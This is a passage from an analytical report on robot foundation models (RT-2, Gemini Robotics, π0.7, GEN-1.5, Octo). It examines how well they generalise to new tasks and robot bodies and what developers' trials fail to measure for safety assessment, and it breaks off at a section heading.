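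Typical diffusion policies seem to memorise their training data more than they generalise from it. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers usually train more than 100 million weights on 50 to 200 demonstrations, and continue until the loss on held-out data is high. Its robot experiments suggest that the policies replay movements from their training data. The paper expects that larger datasets may change this. A robot foundation model trained on hundreds of thousands of recorded episodes might therefore behave differently, but none of this work establishes how many episodes would be enough. Even a policy that generalises over movements must also connect a new image to the right movement, which the theory of mosaics does not address.

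### Where the theorems stop

The bounds on compounding error assume that the robot starts in the same kind of state as the demonstrators and that the physics is the same as in the demonstrations. The small error $\epsilon$ is measured in those familiar states, and the bounds limit how much that error can grow as the robot drifts away from them. In a new kitchen, the first image may already be out-of-distribution. If it is, the measured $\epsilon$ doesn't describe even the robot's first decision, so a bound based on it no longer applies.

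The mathematics of the denoiser can fill this gap if someone adds a rule for comparing images. *Behavioral Denoising* (2026) discusses a diffusion policy by Mishra and Manchester that needs no training and computes each action as a weighted combination of nearby demonstrated actions. It performs competitively with trained policies. A small invented example shows what such a rule can do far from the data. Suppose one recording pairs observation 0 with action $-1$, another pairs observation 1 with action $+1$, and the weights fall off as a Gaussian of width 1 in the distance between observations. Halfway between the recordings, the weights are equal. At observation 10, far from both, the weight on the nearer recording is $e^{9.5}$, or about 13,000, times the other, and the output is $+0.9998$. The weights must sum to 1 however distant the data are, so the policy gives almost all the weight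 to one recording even here, where it has the least evidence.

A trained network need not follow this rule or any other known one. The training loss compares outputs with demonstrations only at recorded images, so two networks with identical losses can send the arm in opposite directions when the camera shows an unfamiliar room. Both could still produce smooth action chunks within the robot's normal range, so smooth motion is not evidence that the action suits the scene. The robot that lifted the pot in the Pennsylvania kitchen moved competently, but the researchers could not have used any of these theorems to predict whether it would reach for the pot or the bottle.

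## Developers' robot trials with new objects, instructions and tasks

Where theory gives no prediction, developers test a real robot with new objects, rooms and instructions and count how often it succeeds. They also choose the tasks, scoring rules and number of attempts, which limits what the counts can prove.

### RT-2: new targets for old movements

In 2023, Google DeepMind trained RT-2 on a fairly narrow set of robot demonstrations and roughly a billion pairs of images and text from the web. The demonstrations, which thirteen robots had recorded in an office kitchen over 17 months, covered only a few skills, such as picking up an object, moving it near another one or opening a drawer. Robot data made up between half and two thirds of the training mixture, depending on the version. Brohan and colleagues included web data so that the model would not lose what it had already learned about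 objects and words while it learned to move an arm.

The main comparison was with RT-1, a much smaller model that was trained on the same robot data but did not start from a vision-language model. The tests covered more than 200 familiar tasks and more than 280 with unseen objects, backgrounds or rooms, most of which involved picking things up and placing them. In the success rates below, a slash separates the easier and harder versions of each test.

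| Condition | RT-1 | RT-2, 55 billion parameters | RT-2, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects | 31% / 43% | 70% / 62% | 84% / 76% |
| New backgrounds | 71% / 9% | 96% / 48% | 75% / 71% |
| New rooms | 26% / 14% | 63% / 35% | 36% / 33% |

Web knowledge made no difference in familiar conditions, but it roughly doubled the average success rate in unfamiliar ones, from 32% to 62%. Both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%, but at a kitchen sink, the easier new setting, one succeeded 63% of the time and the other 36%, so the average is little help in deciding whether to put a robot there. The individual figures are also rough, because the team ran each instruction only one to five times.

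Most of the improvement came from starting with a pretrained vision-language model. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch averaged 9% on the unfamiliar tests. Starting from pretrained weights and training only on robot data raised this to 42%, and adding the web data raised it to 44%. Adding the web data helped the largest model more, raising its average from 52% to 63%. Brohan and colleagues disclose that the 12-billion-parameter version was pretrained partly on robot images that can resemble the test scenes, though without the low-level actions.

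RT-2's developers also tested what they called "emergent" abilities, which depend on knowledge that the robot data did not contain. In one test, they placed a banana on a table with some numbers and told the robot to move it near the sum of two plus one. In another, they asked it to move a drink can to the person with glasses. Each model attempted 38 such instructions five times each, for a total of 190 trials per model. The larger version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of trials and RT-1 in 17%. RT-2 did best at recognising symbols (82%) and much worse at arithmetic (25%).

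In all of these tests, only the choice of object or where to put it was new. The movements stayed within what the robot data covered, a limit that Brohan and colleagues acknowledge. A version of RT-2 that wrote a short plan before acting could work out that a rock would serve as an improvised hammer, but the model did poorly at using tools, wiping with a towel, folding and grasping things by the handle. In a separate table-top setting, a smaller version moved to the correct object and then lost control of it. A pen rolled off the table because it behaved unlike the blocks in the training data.

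Google's public announcement, *Speaking robot*, credited RT-2 with more than the paper did, describing it as having an idea of how to throw away trash "even though it's never been trained to take that action". The two accounts are compatible if throwing something away means picking it up and putting it in a container, which the demonstrations did include. The paper's account is the useful one for a safety assessor, who could not have known which object RT-2 would choose but could have made a fairly complete list of the movements it might attempt.

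### Gemini Robotics: the cost of each kind of change

By 2025 Google DeepMind had far more robot data. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model built on Gemini 2.0 and trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations from two-armed robots, covering thousands of tasks. The generalisation tests covered 85 tasks. About a fifth were familiar, and the rest changed the appearance of the scene, the wording of the instruction or the movement required. The appearance and wording tests were variations on four basic tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box or unzipping a lunch bag.

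| What the testers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% |
| Background | 57% |
| Lighting | 57% |
| Extra objects on the table | 42% |
| Instruction rephrased | 57% |
| Instruction in Spanish | 43% |
| Instruction more descriptive | 43% |
| Instruction with typing errors | 14% |

None of these changes alters what the robot should do, yet each lowered the success rate by at least 22 percentage points. It is also hard to guess which changes hurt most. Misspellings hurt the model much more than a change of language did, although a person who reads "gren grapes" knows what to pick up. Six of the seven scores for changed conditions are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that each came from few attempts, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. The overall drop is better supported because it appears in every row.

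The main chart in *Gemini Robotics* reports progress instead of success, and the model scores 54% on that measure when instructions are misspelled. This is higher than its success rate partly because the scoring rules give partial credit for mistakes. Putting the grapes in the wrong compartment earns half a point, and putting a snack bar in the wrong pocket earns three quarters. Partial credit is a reasonable way to compare models on hard tasks, but it gives a robot that puts an object in the wrong place a better score than one that stops before picking anything up, even though a safety assessor might prefer the second robot.

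When the movement itself had to change, success fell from 67% to 53%. With unfamiliar examples of an object, such as a dress in another size or a different bottle cap, it fell to 29%. When objects were moved to new positions, success was 87%, higher than in the familiar condition, probably because the two tests used different tasks and the ones with moved objects were easier.

The testers ran the models back to back in random order, so that worn motors or changing light would affect all of them equally. They compared Gemini Robotics with a diffusion policy and a reimplementation of π0, both trained on the same data. With changes in appearance, the diffusion policy succeeded in 8% of attempts, the π0 reimplementation in 23% and Gemini Robotics in 50%. The diffusion policy also succeeded in only 8% of attempts at the familiar tasks, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of novelty.

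Another variant of the model first predicted the path that each gripper would follow over the next second, then turned the path into motor commands. This usually improved performance in 100 trials on eight tasks that combined several kinds of novelty. The variant sorted a white toy mouse into the matching pile 79% of the time, compared with 29% for the ordinary model. Engineers can also inspect the predicted path after a failure, but it covers only one second, which is too short to warn a person standing next to the robot.

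Gemini Robotics still needed demonstrations to learn new tasks. With up to 100 demonstrations, which took between 15 minutes and an hour to record, its success rate exceeded 70% on seven of eight short tasks, based on ten attempts at each. A later model could attempt some tasks without demonstrations.

### How π0.7 learns from bad data and imagined pictures

Physical Intelligence announced π0.7 in April 2026. Its training data include ordinary demonstrations, failed attempts, recordings of earlier models acting on their own, and videos of people. Labels for speed, quality and mistakes allow training on bad examples alongside good ones. At run time, the operator requests a completion time at the 15th percentile of the recorded episodes for the task, which is faster than most of them.

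For tasks that need dexterity, Ai and colleagues strengthen these labels with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, the procedure sometimes hides the labels, so the model learns to predict actions both with and without them. At run time, each denoising step follows the direction

$$\nabla_{\mathbf a}\log\pi(\mathbf a\mid\mathbf o,\mathcal C)+\beta\left[\nabla_{\mathbf a}\log\pi(\mathbf a\mid\mathbf o,\mathcal C)-\nabla_{\mathbf a}\log\pi(\mathbf a\mid\mathbf o,\mathcal C_0)\right]$$

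Here $\mathbf a$ is the action chunk, $\mathbf o$ is the observation, $\mathcal C$ is the full prompt and $\mathcal C_0$ is the prompt without the labels. The first term points towards actions that are probable given the full prompt. The bracket is the difference the labels make, and $\beta$ amplifies it. The team set $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2.

A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose the arm's speed in the training data averages 10 cm per second overall and 14 cm per second in episodes labelled fast, with the same Gaussian spread $s$ in both cases. The slope of the log-probability at speed $a$ is then $(10-a)/s^2$ without the label and $(14-a)/s^2$ with it. The guided direction is

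$$\frac{14-a}{s^2}+\beta\,\frac{14-10}{s^2}=\frac{(14+4\beta)-a}{s^2}$$

so the policy now aims for $14+4\beta$. With $\beta=1.7$ that is 20.8 cm per second, well above the average even of the fast episodes. Real action distributions are more complicated, but guidance can in principle push a robot past what its demonstrators usually did, which is a reason to keep a programmed speed limit underneath the policy.

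The other main component is a world model, a network that predicts what a scene will look like. It has 14 billion parameters and began as an image generator. Given the current camera images and a short instruction such as "open the fridge door", it generates the view each camera should have when that step is complete. The policy receives these subgoal images along with the text, which leaves out details such as where on the handle the gripper should be.

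Ai and colleagues included subgoal images in only a quarter of the training examples, because the network learns much faster when it has a picture of the near future and only has to work out which movement connects two images. Some of these images were real frames from later in the same episode, and others came from the world model, so that the policy would learn to handle flaws in generated pictures. At run time the system generates a new subgoal when the instruction changes or after four seconds, which takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre graphics processors. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, so if someone moves the object, the robot may work towards an outdated picture for several seconds. The policy still receives current camera images, which may correct for this.

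### Instructions that run against the data

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, to see whether it would follow instructions more reliably than earlier models. They gave it 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each, such as tidying items, opening furniture and cleaning up a spill. They report a high overall success rate, well above those of its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6. They also gave indirect instructions involving a table of crockery and food, such as asking for the object one would use to eat soup. All the models could follow plain instructions, but π0.7 did much better on the indirect ones, and subgoal images improved its performance further.

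Two tests required the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In the company's data, clearing a table always means putting rubbish in the trash and dishes in a bin for washing up. In "reverse bussing", the robot has to throw away seven dishes or utensils and put five pieces of rubbish in the dish bin. In "reverse fridge to microwave", it has to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, when the team had only collected data for the other direction. The older models struggled with both tasks, while π0.7 could do them. The subgoal images were critical for the microwave task. The world model could draw a plate in a fridge using what it had learned from ordinary pictures, which gave the policy a target that its robot data had never paired with that scene.

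A high score in reverse bussing is good evidence that the instruction had an effect, because a robot that follows its usual habit scores 0 out of 12. However, a robot that threw everything in the trash would still earn seven points. In the microwave task, four of the six points are for opening and closing doors and two are for moving the plate, so a partial score could come mostly from handling doors, which doesn't require the robot to reverse its usual behavior.

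A robot that does what it is told is easier to control than one that picks up the pot whatever the instruction. But this ability also removes an accidental safeguard. A model that could only repeat the habits in its training data would have kept putting plates in the dish bin even if someone told it to throw them away.

### The air fryer

π0.7 differs most clearly from RT-2 in that it could do tasks for which its developers had collected no robot data. These included pressing down the plunger of a coffee press, scooping rice into a cooker, spinning a desk fan and wiping headphones with a cloth. Wiping was one of RT-2's listed failures. The company gives "wipe the counter" as an example of a training instruction for π0.7, so the movement was not entirely new to the model, but wiping headphones was.

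The model could not complete longer tasks without help. Ai and colleagues report in the company's announcement that when asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it through the job one step at a time, with separate instructions for lifting the potato and for opening the appliance. The team got similar results with emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. The older models did very poorly even with coaching.

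The team then recorded the coaching sessions and used them to train a second model, which looks at the scene and produces the next spoken-style instruction. Across five tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as it had with a human coach. Nobody demonstrated the movements at any point. A user could therefore extend what a robot does just by talking to it and saving the transcript. This would skip the hours of teleoperation during which an engineer might notice a hazard.

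Ai and colleagues write that they first saw this ability when they asked the model to operate various kitchen appliances. They then searched at length for the source of its knowledge about air fryers, and found two of their own episodes in which a robot closed one, plus some recordings in DROID, an open dataset from a different robot arm. They suspect that the web data also contributed, but they could not separate the sources.

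The developers found this ability by trying it, and even with full access to the data they could only partly explain it. They could not have listed in advance which appliances the robot would be able to open. This matters more for safety than the success rate, because nobody assesses the burn risk of an air fryer for a robot that nobody expects to use one. The risks of a partial attempt go unassessed for the same reason, and a robot that can get halfway through a task may leave a hot drawer open.

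### Recombination or recall

Ai and colleagues interpret these results as compositional generalisation, meaning that the model combines separately learned skills to do something new. The Decoder is sceptical in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. In the DROID clip that the company published, the arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is structurally almost the same task as putting a sweet potato inside. The Decoder compares this with data contamination in language models, where a test question also appears in the training text.

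The company replies that the episodes look quite different from what the robot did in the test. This is true of the robot body and the surroundings, but less obviously of the sequence of steps. The company also argues that it hardly matters whether the behaviour is new or a fresh combination of old parts, and it makes no difference to a user who wants a potato cooked. Ai and colleagues concede that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations, but argue that this is what compositional generalisation means.

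The distinction does not seem to matter for usefulness, but it does matter for prediction. If the model needs a similar task in its data, a thorough search of the data would give a rough limit on what the robot might do. If it combines skills freely, no search would cover all the possible combinations. Even on the sceptical reading, the team did not have this limit in advance, because they searched the data only after they had seen the behaviour and knew what to look for.

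The best experimental evidence that variety in the training data helps, beyond quantity alone, comes from a test by Ai and colleagues. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. On the short unseen tasks, the version without the most varied data did much worse, while the version with the random cut still did well.

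However, this result fits both readings. The most varied fifth of the data probably also contains the few episodes that happen to resemble a test task, so removing it takes away both the near-copies and the parts the model could combine in new ways. A sharper test would remove only the air fryer episodes, retrain the model and see whether coaching still worked. Even then, the task would not be completely new to the model, because the training mixture includes web data.

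In the paper's discussion, Ai and colleagues say that success rates often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and are 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. They chose the unseen tasks themselves, so the range is not an estimate for a task that a customer might pick. They did keep the robot's own attempts at the generalisation tests out of its training data, which removes one way the results could have been inflated.

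Small samples add further uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Rare accidents are much harder to measure. If $n$ independent attempts produce no accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the same confidence level. For 190 rollouts, the size of RT-2's "emergent" test, that would be one accident in every 63 attempts. If all of RT-2's roughly 6,000 trials had used one model and produced no accidents, the rate could still be as high as one in 2,000. At that rate, a household robot that performed 100 actions a day would have an accident about every 20 days. The calculation also assumes that the household resembles the test site, which is uncertain.

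### Newer models and wider use

Later in 2026, the American company Generalist reported behaviour that is even harder to list in advance. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes how researchers taught a robot running the company's GEN-1.5 model to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush. They then replaced the brush with objects the robot had never been taught to use for this task. Given a banana, it laid the fruit flat on the table and swept with it. Given a dustpan, it stopped sweeping, brought in its other arm, pushed the blocks onto the pan, lifted it and tipped them into the bowl.

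In 2023, RT-2 could choose a tool but was poor at using one, so the banana result is an advance. It also gives an assessor less reason to rely on a fixed list of movements. For example, someone who watched only the brush demonstrations might have judged it safe to stand beside the second arm.

GEN-1.5 can also attempt a new task after a single demonstration. A person performs the task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the model then tries it from other starting positions with no change to its weights. According to Li, Generalist describes this as closer to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. This resembles the position on "remixing" and has the same implication for safety, that the ability was mostly present before anyone prompted it. The company's previous model, GEN-1, averaged 99% on several simple tasks, but good results on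 familiar tasks don't show what else a model can almost do.

Some developers now start from networks pretrained to generate video instead of vision-language models. They hope that a network that can predict how a scene will unfold has learned something about physics that is missing from captions. π0.7 uses part of this idea for its subgoal images, but these are static images rather than video, and the policy itself remains a vision-language-action model (VLA).

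Developers' trials also cover a shrinking share of the places where these models run. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside businesses as a trial service (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers upload recordings of their own tasks, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run their robots through its servers. The company tested the service with partners in several industries before the launch. But if only one customer has a particular task, the robot's first attempt at it in unfamiliar conditions will probably take place on that customer's premises, possibly with people nearby.

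## Developers' robot trials with new robot bodies

A business may run a robot foundation model on a robot that the model's developer never used. Engineers call a robot's body its embodiment, which includes its arms, grippers and cameras and the way software controls them. A new embodiment changes the policy's camera images, as a new kitchen does, but it also changes how the robot moves in response to the policy's outputs, including how hard it can hit something.

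### Why the same command moves two robots differently

Suppose a policy tells a shoulder joint to turn by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The gripper moves 5 cm if the arm is half a metre long and 10 cm if it is a metre long. Designers can avoid this mismatch by having the policy output the movement of the gripper and leaving other software to work out the joint angles. For a small gripper movement $\Delta\mathbf{x}$, that software solves

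$$\Delta\mathbf{x} = J(\mathbf{q})\,\Delta\mathbf{q}$$

for the joint movement $\Delta\mathbf{q}$. The matrix $J$ depends on the current joint angles $\mathbf{q}$ and on the lengths and arrangement of the arm's segments. Two robots whose grippers follow the same path can therefore swing their elbows through different parts of the room, and a demonstration on one doesn't show whether the other will clear a lamp or a person's head.

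Force changes too. A common way to drive a joint towards its target angle is to set the motor's torque to

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $q$ is the current angle and $\dot{q}$ is its speed. The gain $K_p$ sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target, and $K_d$ damps the motion. If an obstacle stops the joint 0.1 radians short, the motor keeps pushing with a torque of $0.1\,K_p$. A heavier arm generally needs a larger gain to follow the same motion, so it pushes harder against whatever is in the way. It also strikes harder. In the simplest model of an impact, a mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ meets a springy surface of stiffness $k$, and the peak force is $v\sqrt{km}$. Five times the moving mass at the same speed gives about 2.2 times the force.

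In their survey *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) write that a different gripper or mobile base changes how a robot makes contact with an object and recovers from an error. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* that the gripper can matter more than the arm. They trained policies in simulation on demonstrations from three robot arms, then added 50 human demonstrations per task from a new target robot. All the robots took commands in the same format and ran the same controller.

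One target robot was a Panda arm with a gripper that also appeared in the earlier data. A policy that started from 3,000 demonstrations per task on the other robots often performed as well as one that started from 900 demonstrations on the Panda itself. With the Panda's original gripper, which was not in the earlier data, the policy fell well short of that standard. These policies also learned to predict cues that look similar on every robot, such as the gripper's path across the image. The tests covered only four kitchen tasks, but they separate the effect of the gripper from that of the arm, which trials on real robots rarely do.

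### How one network controls several bodies

A single network needs some way to produce commands for robots that differ in their number of joints and in what their controllers accept. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled more than a million recorded episodes from 22 robots and reduced every action to seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for its opening. They rescaled each dataset's actions to a common range before training, and at run time the software reverses the scaling for the robot in use. In its usual form, the reversal is

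$$a = m_r + s_r z$$

where $z$ is the model's output, $a$ is the command, and $m_r$ and $s_r$ are the centre and spread of that movement in the data from robot $r$. With $m_r = 0$, an output of 0.5 means 1 cm on a robot whose spread is 2 cm, and 5 cm on one whose spread is 10 cm. An engineer who loads the constants for the wrong robot would get movements five times too large from a policy that is working correctly. The shared format also hides differences in meaning, because the same seven numbers can stand for positions on one robot and velocities on another.

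Other designs keep more of each robot's own format. RoboCat (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) outputs as many action tokens as a given robot needs. Developers can attach a new output head or sensor to Octo while keeping its transformer's pretrained weights. Designers can also size the action vector for the robot with the most action dimensions and fill the unused entries with zeros for other robots.

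π0.7 uses a label. Its training data contain both joint commands and gripper commands, and a word in the prompt tells the model which to produce. The example prompt that Ai and colleagues print does not name the robot, so the network presumably has to infer the body from the camera images and joint readings. In their tests with earlier models, neither type of command had a clear advantage on new bodies, and they used joint commands for the main trials.

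*WLA³*, a robot model from September 2026, is one of a newer group of designs that mix these approaches. Its paper describes another model, Being-H0.5, that gives corresponding parts of different robots the same slot in the action vector and combines shared output networks with robot-specific ones. A third, Qwen-RobotManip, expresses gripper movements relative to the camera. All these designs let one network control several bodies, but that doesn't establish that a movement learned on one body is safe on another.

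### Adapting to a new body with new demonstrations

The most dependable way to move a policy to a new robot is to record more data on that robot. Google DeepMind ran an early large test of this with RoboCat, a model that an operator instructs by showing it a picture of the finished result. RoboCat learned from simulated and real Sawyer and Panda arms, all with two-fingered grippers. Bousmalis and colleagues then tried it on a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand, which needs 14 numbers per action, compared with at most seven for the other robots.

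A version of RoboCat with a narrower training set never succeeded on the KUKA without new data. The full version lifted a plastic gear in 56% of attempts after 500 demonstrations and in 86% after 1,000. The narrower version's failure is unsurprising, because both the sensor readings and the commands had a new format. Its success rate also provides little evidence about safety, because it does not measure how the arm moved during failed attempts. Bousmalis and colleagues warn that transfer between bodies can cause undesired movements "such as high gain motor actuation", which corresponds to a large $K_p$ in the formula above. Their robots had built-in safety mechanisms and a controller that yields to contact.

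They also built what they call a self-improvement loop. People record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task, and the team fine-tunes the model on them. The fine-tuned model then practises the task on real robots, which generates far more data. A separate network uses the images to classify each attempt as a success or a failure. The team then trains the next general model on the old and new recordings together. In a test with a smaller model, adding both the demonstrations and the self-generated data gave better results on all four tasks than adding the demonstrations alone. The robots do not learn while they act, and people start and stop the data collection.

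The loop evaluates an attempt only by its final state. Bousmalis and colleagues chose tasks whose success is visible in that state, and the procedure can label any recording, including a failure, with its last image as the goal. A rough or forceful attempt would then enter the training data as a correct way to reach that image. The researchers ran only one round and did not test whether rough handling builds up over several.

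Octo needed less data. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned it with about 100 demonstrations per set-up, which took under five hours on one graphics card. They compared it with a smaller network that they trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, and ran 20 trials of each. Four of their six set-ups changed the robot, its sensors or its type of command:

| What was new | Octo | Trained from scratch |
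|---|---|---|
| Force readings, for inserting a peg | 70% | 10% |
| Joint commands, for picking up an object | 60% | 0% |
| A different single arm | 100% | 20% |
| Two arms with joint commands | 80% | 20% |

Across all six set-ups, Octo averaged 72% success and the network trained from scratch averaged 20%. The perfect score came from only 20 trials, so the true failure rate there could still be about 15%. Octo often did better without the wrist camera, which has the closest view of what the gripper is touching. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, of which only 27% included wrist images. The tests they call "zero-shot" used robots and settings that matched the training data, so they are not evidence about new bodies.

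By 2026, developers were advertising their models' ability to adapt to new robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a model small enough to run on the robot's own computer. According to Parada, it adapts to new two-armed robots within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even when their shape, sensors and number of joints are very different. The demonstrations used three such robots, the Dexmate, the SO101 and the Trossen.

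The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), gives success rates for two of them. As the hours of data per task increased, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. The adapted SO101 still failed in almost half its attempts, so "adapts" in the announcement should not be read as "works reliably". The card also states that the model generalises only to a limited extent to out-of-distribution tasks. An owner who records 200 examples should expect help with the tasks in those examples, but may not get everything the model can do on other robots.

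When developers adapt a model with new teleoperation data, someone operates the new body for hours and might notice a hazard. The data also records how that body normally moves. Transferring a model without new data removes this chance to notice hazards and leaves no such recording.

### Skills that pass from one robot to another

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether a robot can learn skills from other robots' data. They retrained two existing designs on recordings from nine robot arms and called the resulting models RT-1-X, which has 35 million parameters, and RT-2-X, which has 55 billion. They ran 3,600 evaluation trials on six robots.

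RT-1-X beat the models that individual laboratories had built for their own robots on four of five small datasets, with an average success rate 50% higher in relative terms. On Google's robot, which already had a large dataset, RT-1 succeeded in 92% of attempts at familiar tasks, but RT-1-X, the same small network trained on pooled data from several robots, succeeded in only 73%. The much larger RT-2-X succeeded in 91%. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that when a robot already has a large dataset, its network needs enough capacity to benefit from other robots' data.

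The developers then gave Google's robot tasks that appeared only in the data from the WidowX, a different arm. RT-2, which was trained only on data from Google's robot and the web, succeeded in 27.3% of attempts, and RT-2-X in 75.8%. Removing the main WidowX dataset from training lowered RT-2-X's success rate to 42.8%, so much of the gain probably came from that arm's data.

A safety assessor listing the movements that RT-2-X might attempt has to include what people did with every other robot in the dataset, some of which may be lighter or slower than the one under assessment. However, both the WidowX and Google's robot were in the training data, and O'Neill and colleagues say they did not study generalisation to new robots.

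Later results have been mixed. Sridhar and colleagues note that models trained on many robots often do not significantly outperform models trained only on data from the target robot.

### Folding shirts on a heavier robot

π0.7 provides the most striking evidence of transfer without new demonstrations. Ai and colleagues first tried tasks that mainly involve picking up and placing objects. Several types of robot had supplied data for setting a table, and every model they tested could do this on a robot that had not. Packing a bag into a backpack and stacking food containers required transfer from a pair of large UR5e industrial arms to a smaller two-armed robot. Here π0.5 did very poorly, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. The widest gap was in putting shirts into a paper bag, where the data came from the small two-armed robot and the test used a single UR5e. π0.7 did much better than both predecessors.

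The shirt-folding test also went from light arms to heavy ones. The company had collected most of its folding data on the small robot and none on the pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. In the company's announcement, Ai and colleagues write that the UR5e arms are hard to teleoperate because of their inertia and imprecise grippers, and that "to our surprise" the robot could fold laundry consistently.

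For comparison, the team recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation. All knew the small robot well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without practice.

| | Full success | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with generated subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Ten expert operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The success rates are nearly identical, but the samples are small, so the true rates could differ more. With about 30 human attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the operators' success rate runs from roughly 63% to 91%. The paper's text does not give the number of attempts by π0.7. The operators were also on their first few tries at an awkward remote-control task and would probably improve with practice.

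When π0.7 failed, it apparently failed earlier or more completely than the human operators did, a difference that can't be seen from success rates alone. A fully successful fold earns all six points, or 100% progress. If π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts and averaged 85.6% progress overall, its failed attempts must have averaged $(85.6 - 80)/0.20$, or 28%. The same calculation gives 53% for the operators. However, the comparison rests on only about six human failures and an unknown number by the model.

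π0.7's shirt folding on the UR5e pair was "zero-shot" only in the sense that the model had no folding data from that robot. It did have data from the pair doing other tasks, such as packing the backpack, though the company calls the pair one of the least represented robots in its training set. RoboCat had no training data from the KUKA arm, and its success rate on that arm was zero. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that a current model could fold shirts on a robot it has no data from.

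The heavier robot also reacted more slowly. It ran at 20 steps a second and the lighter robots at 50, so it followed each action chunk for 0.75 or 1.25 seconds before switching to a new one, while they switched after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

### Checking a strategy that no demonstrator used

In two of these tests, π0.7 moved differently from the demonstrations of the task. People bagging shirts with the small robot had held the bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other, but the single UR5e used its longer reach to simply pick up the shirt and place it in the bag. People folding shirts with the small robot had often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, to hold the cloth against the table before lifting it, while π0.7 gripped the cloth vertically on the UR5e pair.

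An engineer can check a replayed motion in advance. From the recorded gripper path and the equation for $\Delta\mathbf{q}$, the engineer can calculate the joint angles that the new arm would need, then simulate the motion to see whether the arm would hit the table, itself or the limits of its joints. This check needs a path to start from, and the folding demonstrations did not contain one for the vertical grasp. An assessor who had studied every recording of the task would therefore have prepared for the wrong movement.

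There is a good argument that the new strategy was still safer than replay. Ai and colleagues judge the vertical grasp better suited to the UR5e arms' position and movement. Replaying the tilted approach with a heavy, imprecise arm might have pressed it into the table or strained it at the edge of its reach, and replay's predictability would have been little help if the movement itself was bad. The paper does not compare the two grasps on the UR5e arms, though, so the vertical grasp's advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

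It is also unclear how new the strategies were. In the bagging test, a robot with one arm could not hold the bag open while filling it, so it could not use the demonstrated method. Picking something up with one arm and putting it down elsewhere is among the most common movements in robot datasets. The vertical grasp may have come from the UR5e pair's recordings of other tasks, a possibility Ai and colleagues do not discuss. If it did, an assessor could have found it by reviewing all of the pair's recordings instead of only the folding data. Reviewing all of a robot's recordings would then be a useful rule for predicting transfer, and the developers could test it by removing vertical grasps from the UR5e data and retraining.

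Ai and colleagues found that the subgoal images significantly improved folding on the new robot. As another check, a person or program could in principle inspect each image before the arm moves, but the robot would then have to stop and wait for approval, which it did not do in the trials. A still image also doesn't show speed or force, the quantities most likely to change on a heavier arm.

For now, an assessor has to test the transferred skill on the robot that will use it, because success on a lighter robot is weak evidence about the harm a heavier one could do. Ai and colleagues recommend transferring skills from cheap, light robots that are easy to steer to industrial arms, where demonstrations are expensive. Developers who do this save money by skipping human-operated practice on the industrial arm, which can do more damage than the lighter robot.

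### What the trials did not measure

The scoring rules for shirt folding award one point for each of three folds, allowing five inches of misalignment, and up to three points for the quality of the result. They do not cover contact forces, near misses or the path of the elbows. The results include no trials in which a person reached into the workspace, so the consequences of the heavy arms' longer reaction time were not measured.

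Google DeepMind went somewhat further with On-Device 2. It says it tracked collision rates and motion quality on specific robots, but the model card gives no figures for either. The company recommends using the model with other safeguards, including a separate model that judges whether an action is safe and low-level software that avoids collisions and controls force. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the owner of a new robot to build and test much of the protection.

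The gap extends beyond these developers. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods for sharing skills between robots by the main work that remains on the target robot. The categories ranged from connecting a plan to the robot's skills, through calibration and contact, to stopping safely and recovering after a failure. Three researchers classified the methods independently, often disagreed on this question, and then settled their disagreements. They placed none of the 21 in the category for safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues conclude that safe stopping and recovery have not yet become a central research target for robot foundation models, not that the problem is solved. They propose that developers report the causes of failures and the work needed to adapt the robot alongside the success rate.

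## Laboratory tests of whether diffusion policies generalise or replay demonstrations

An assessor can list everything a robot might do by watching its recorded demonstrations if its policy only replays them, but not if the policy composes new movements. Success rates don't show whether a policy is replaying or composing, because either kind of movement can pick up a cup. Several laboratories have therefore compared a policy's movements with its training data, or changed the data to see how the policy's behaviour changes.

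### The cup experiment
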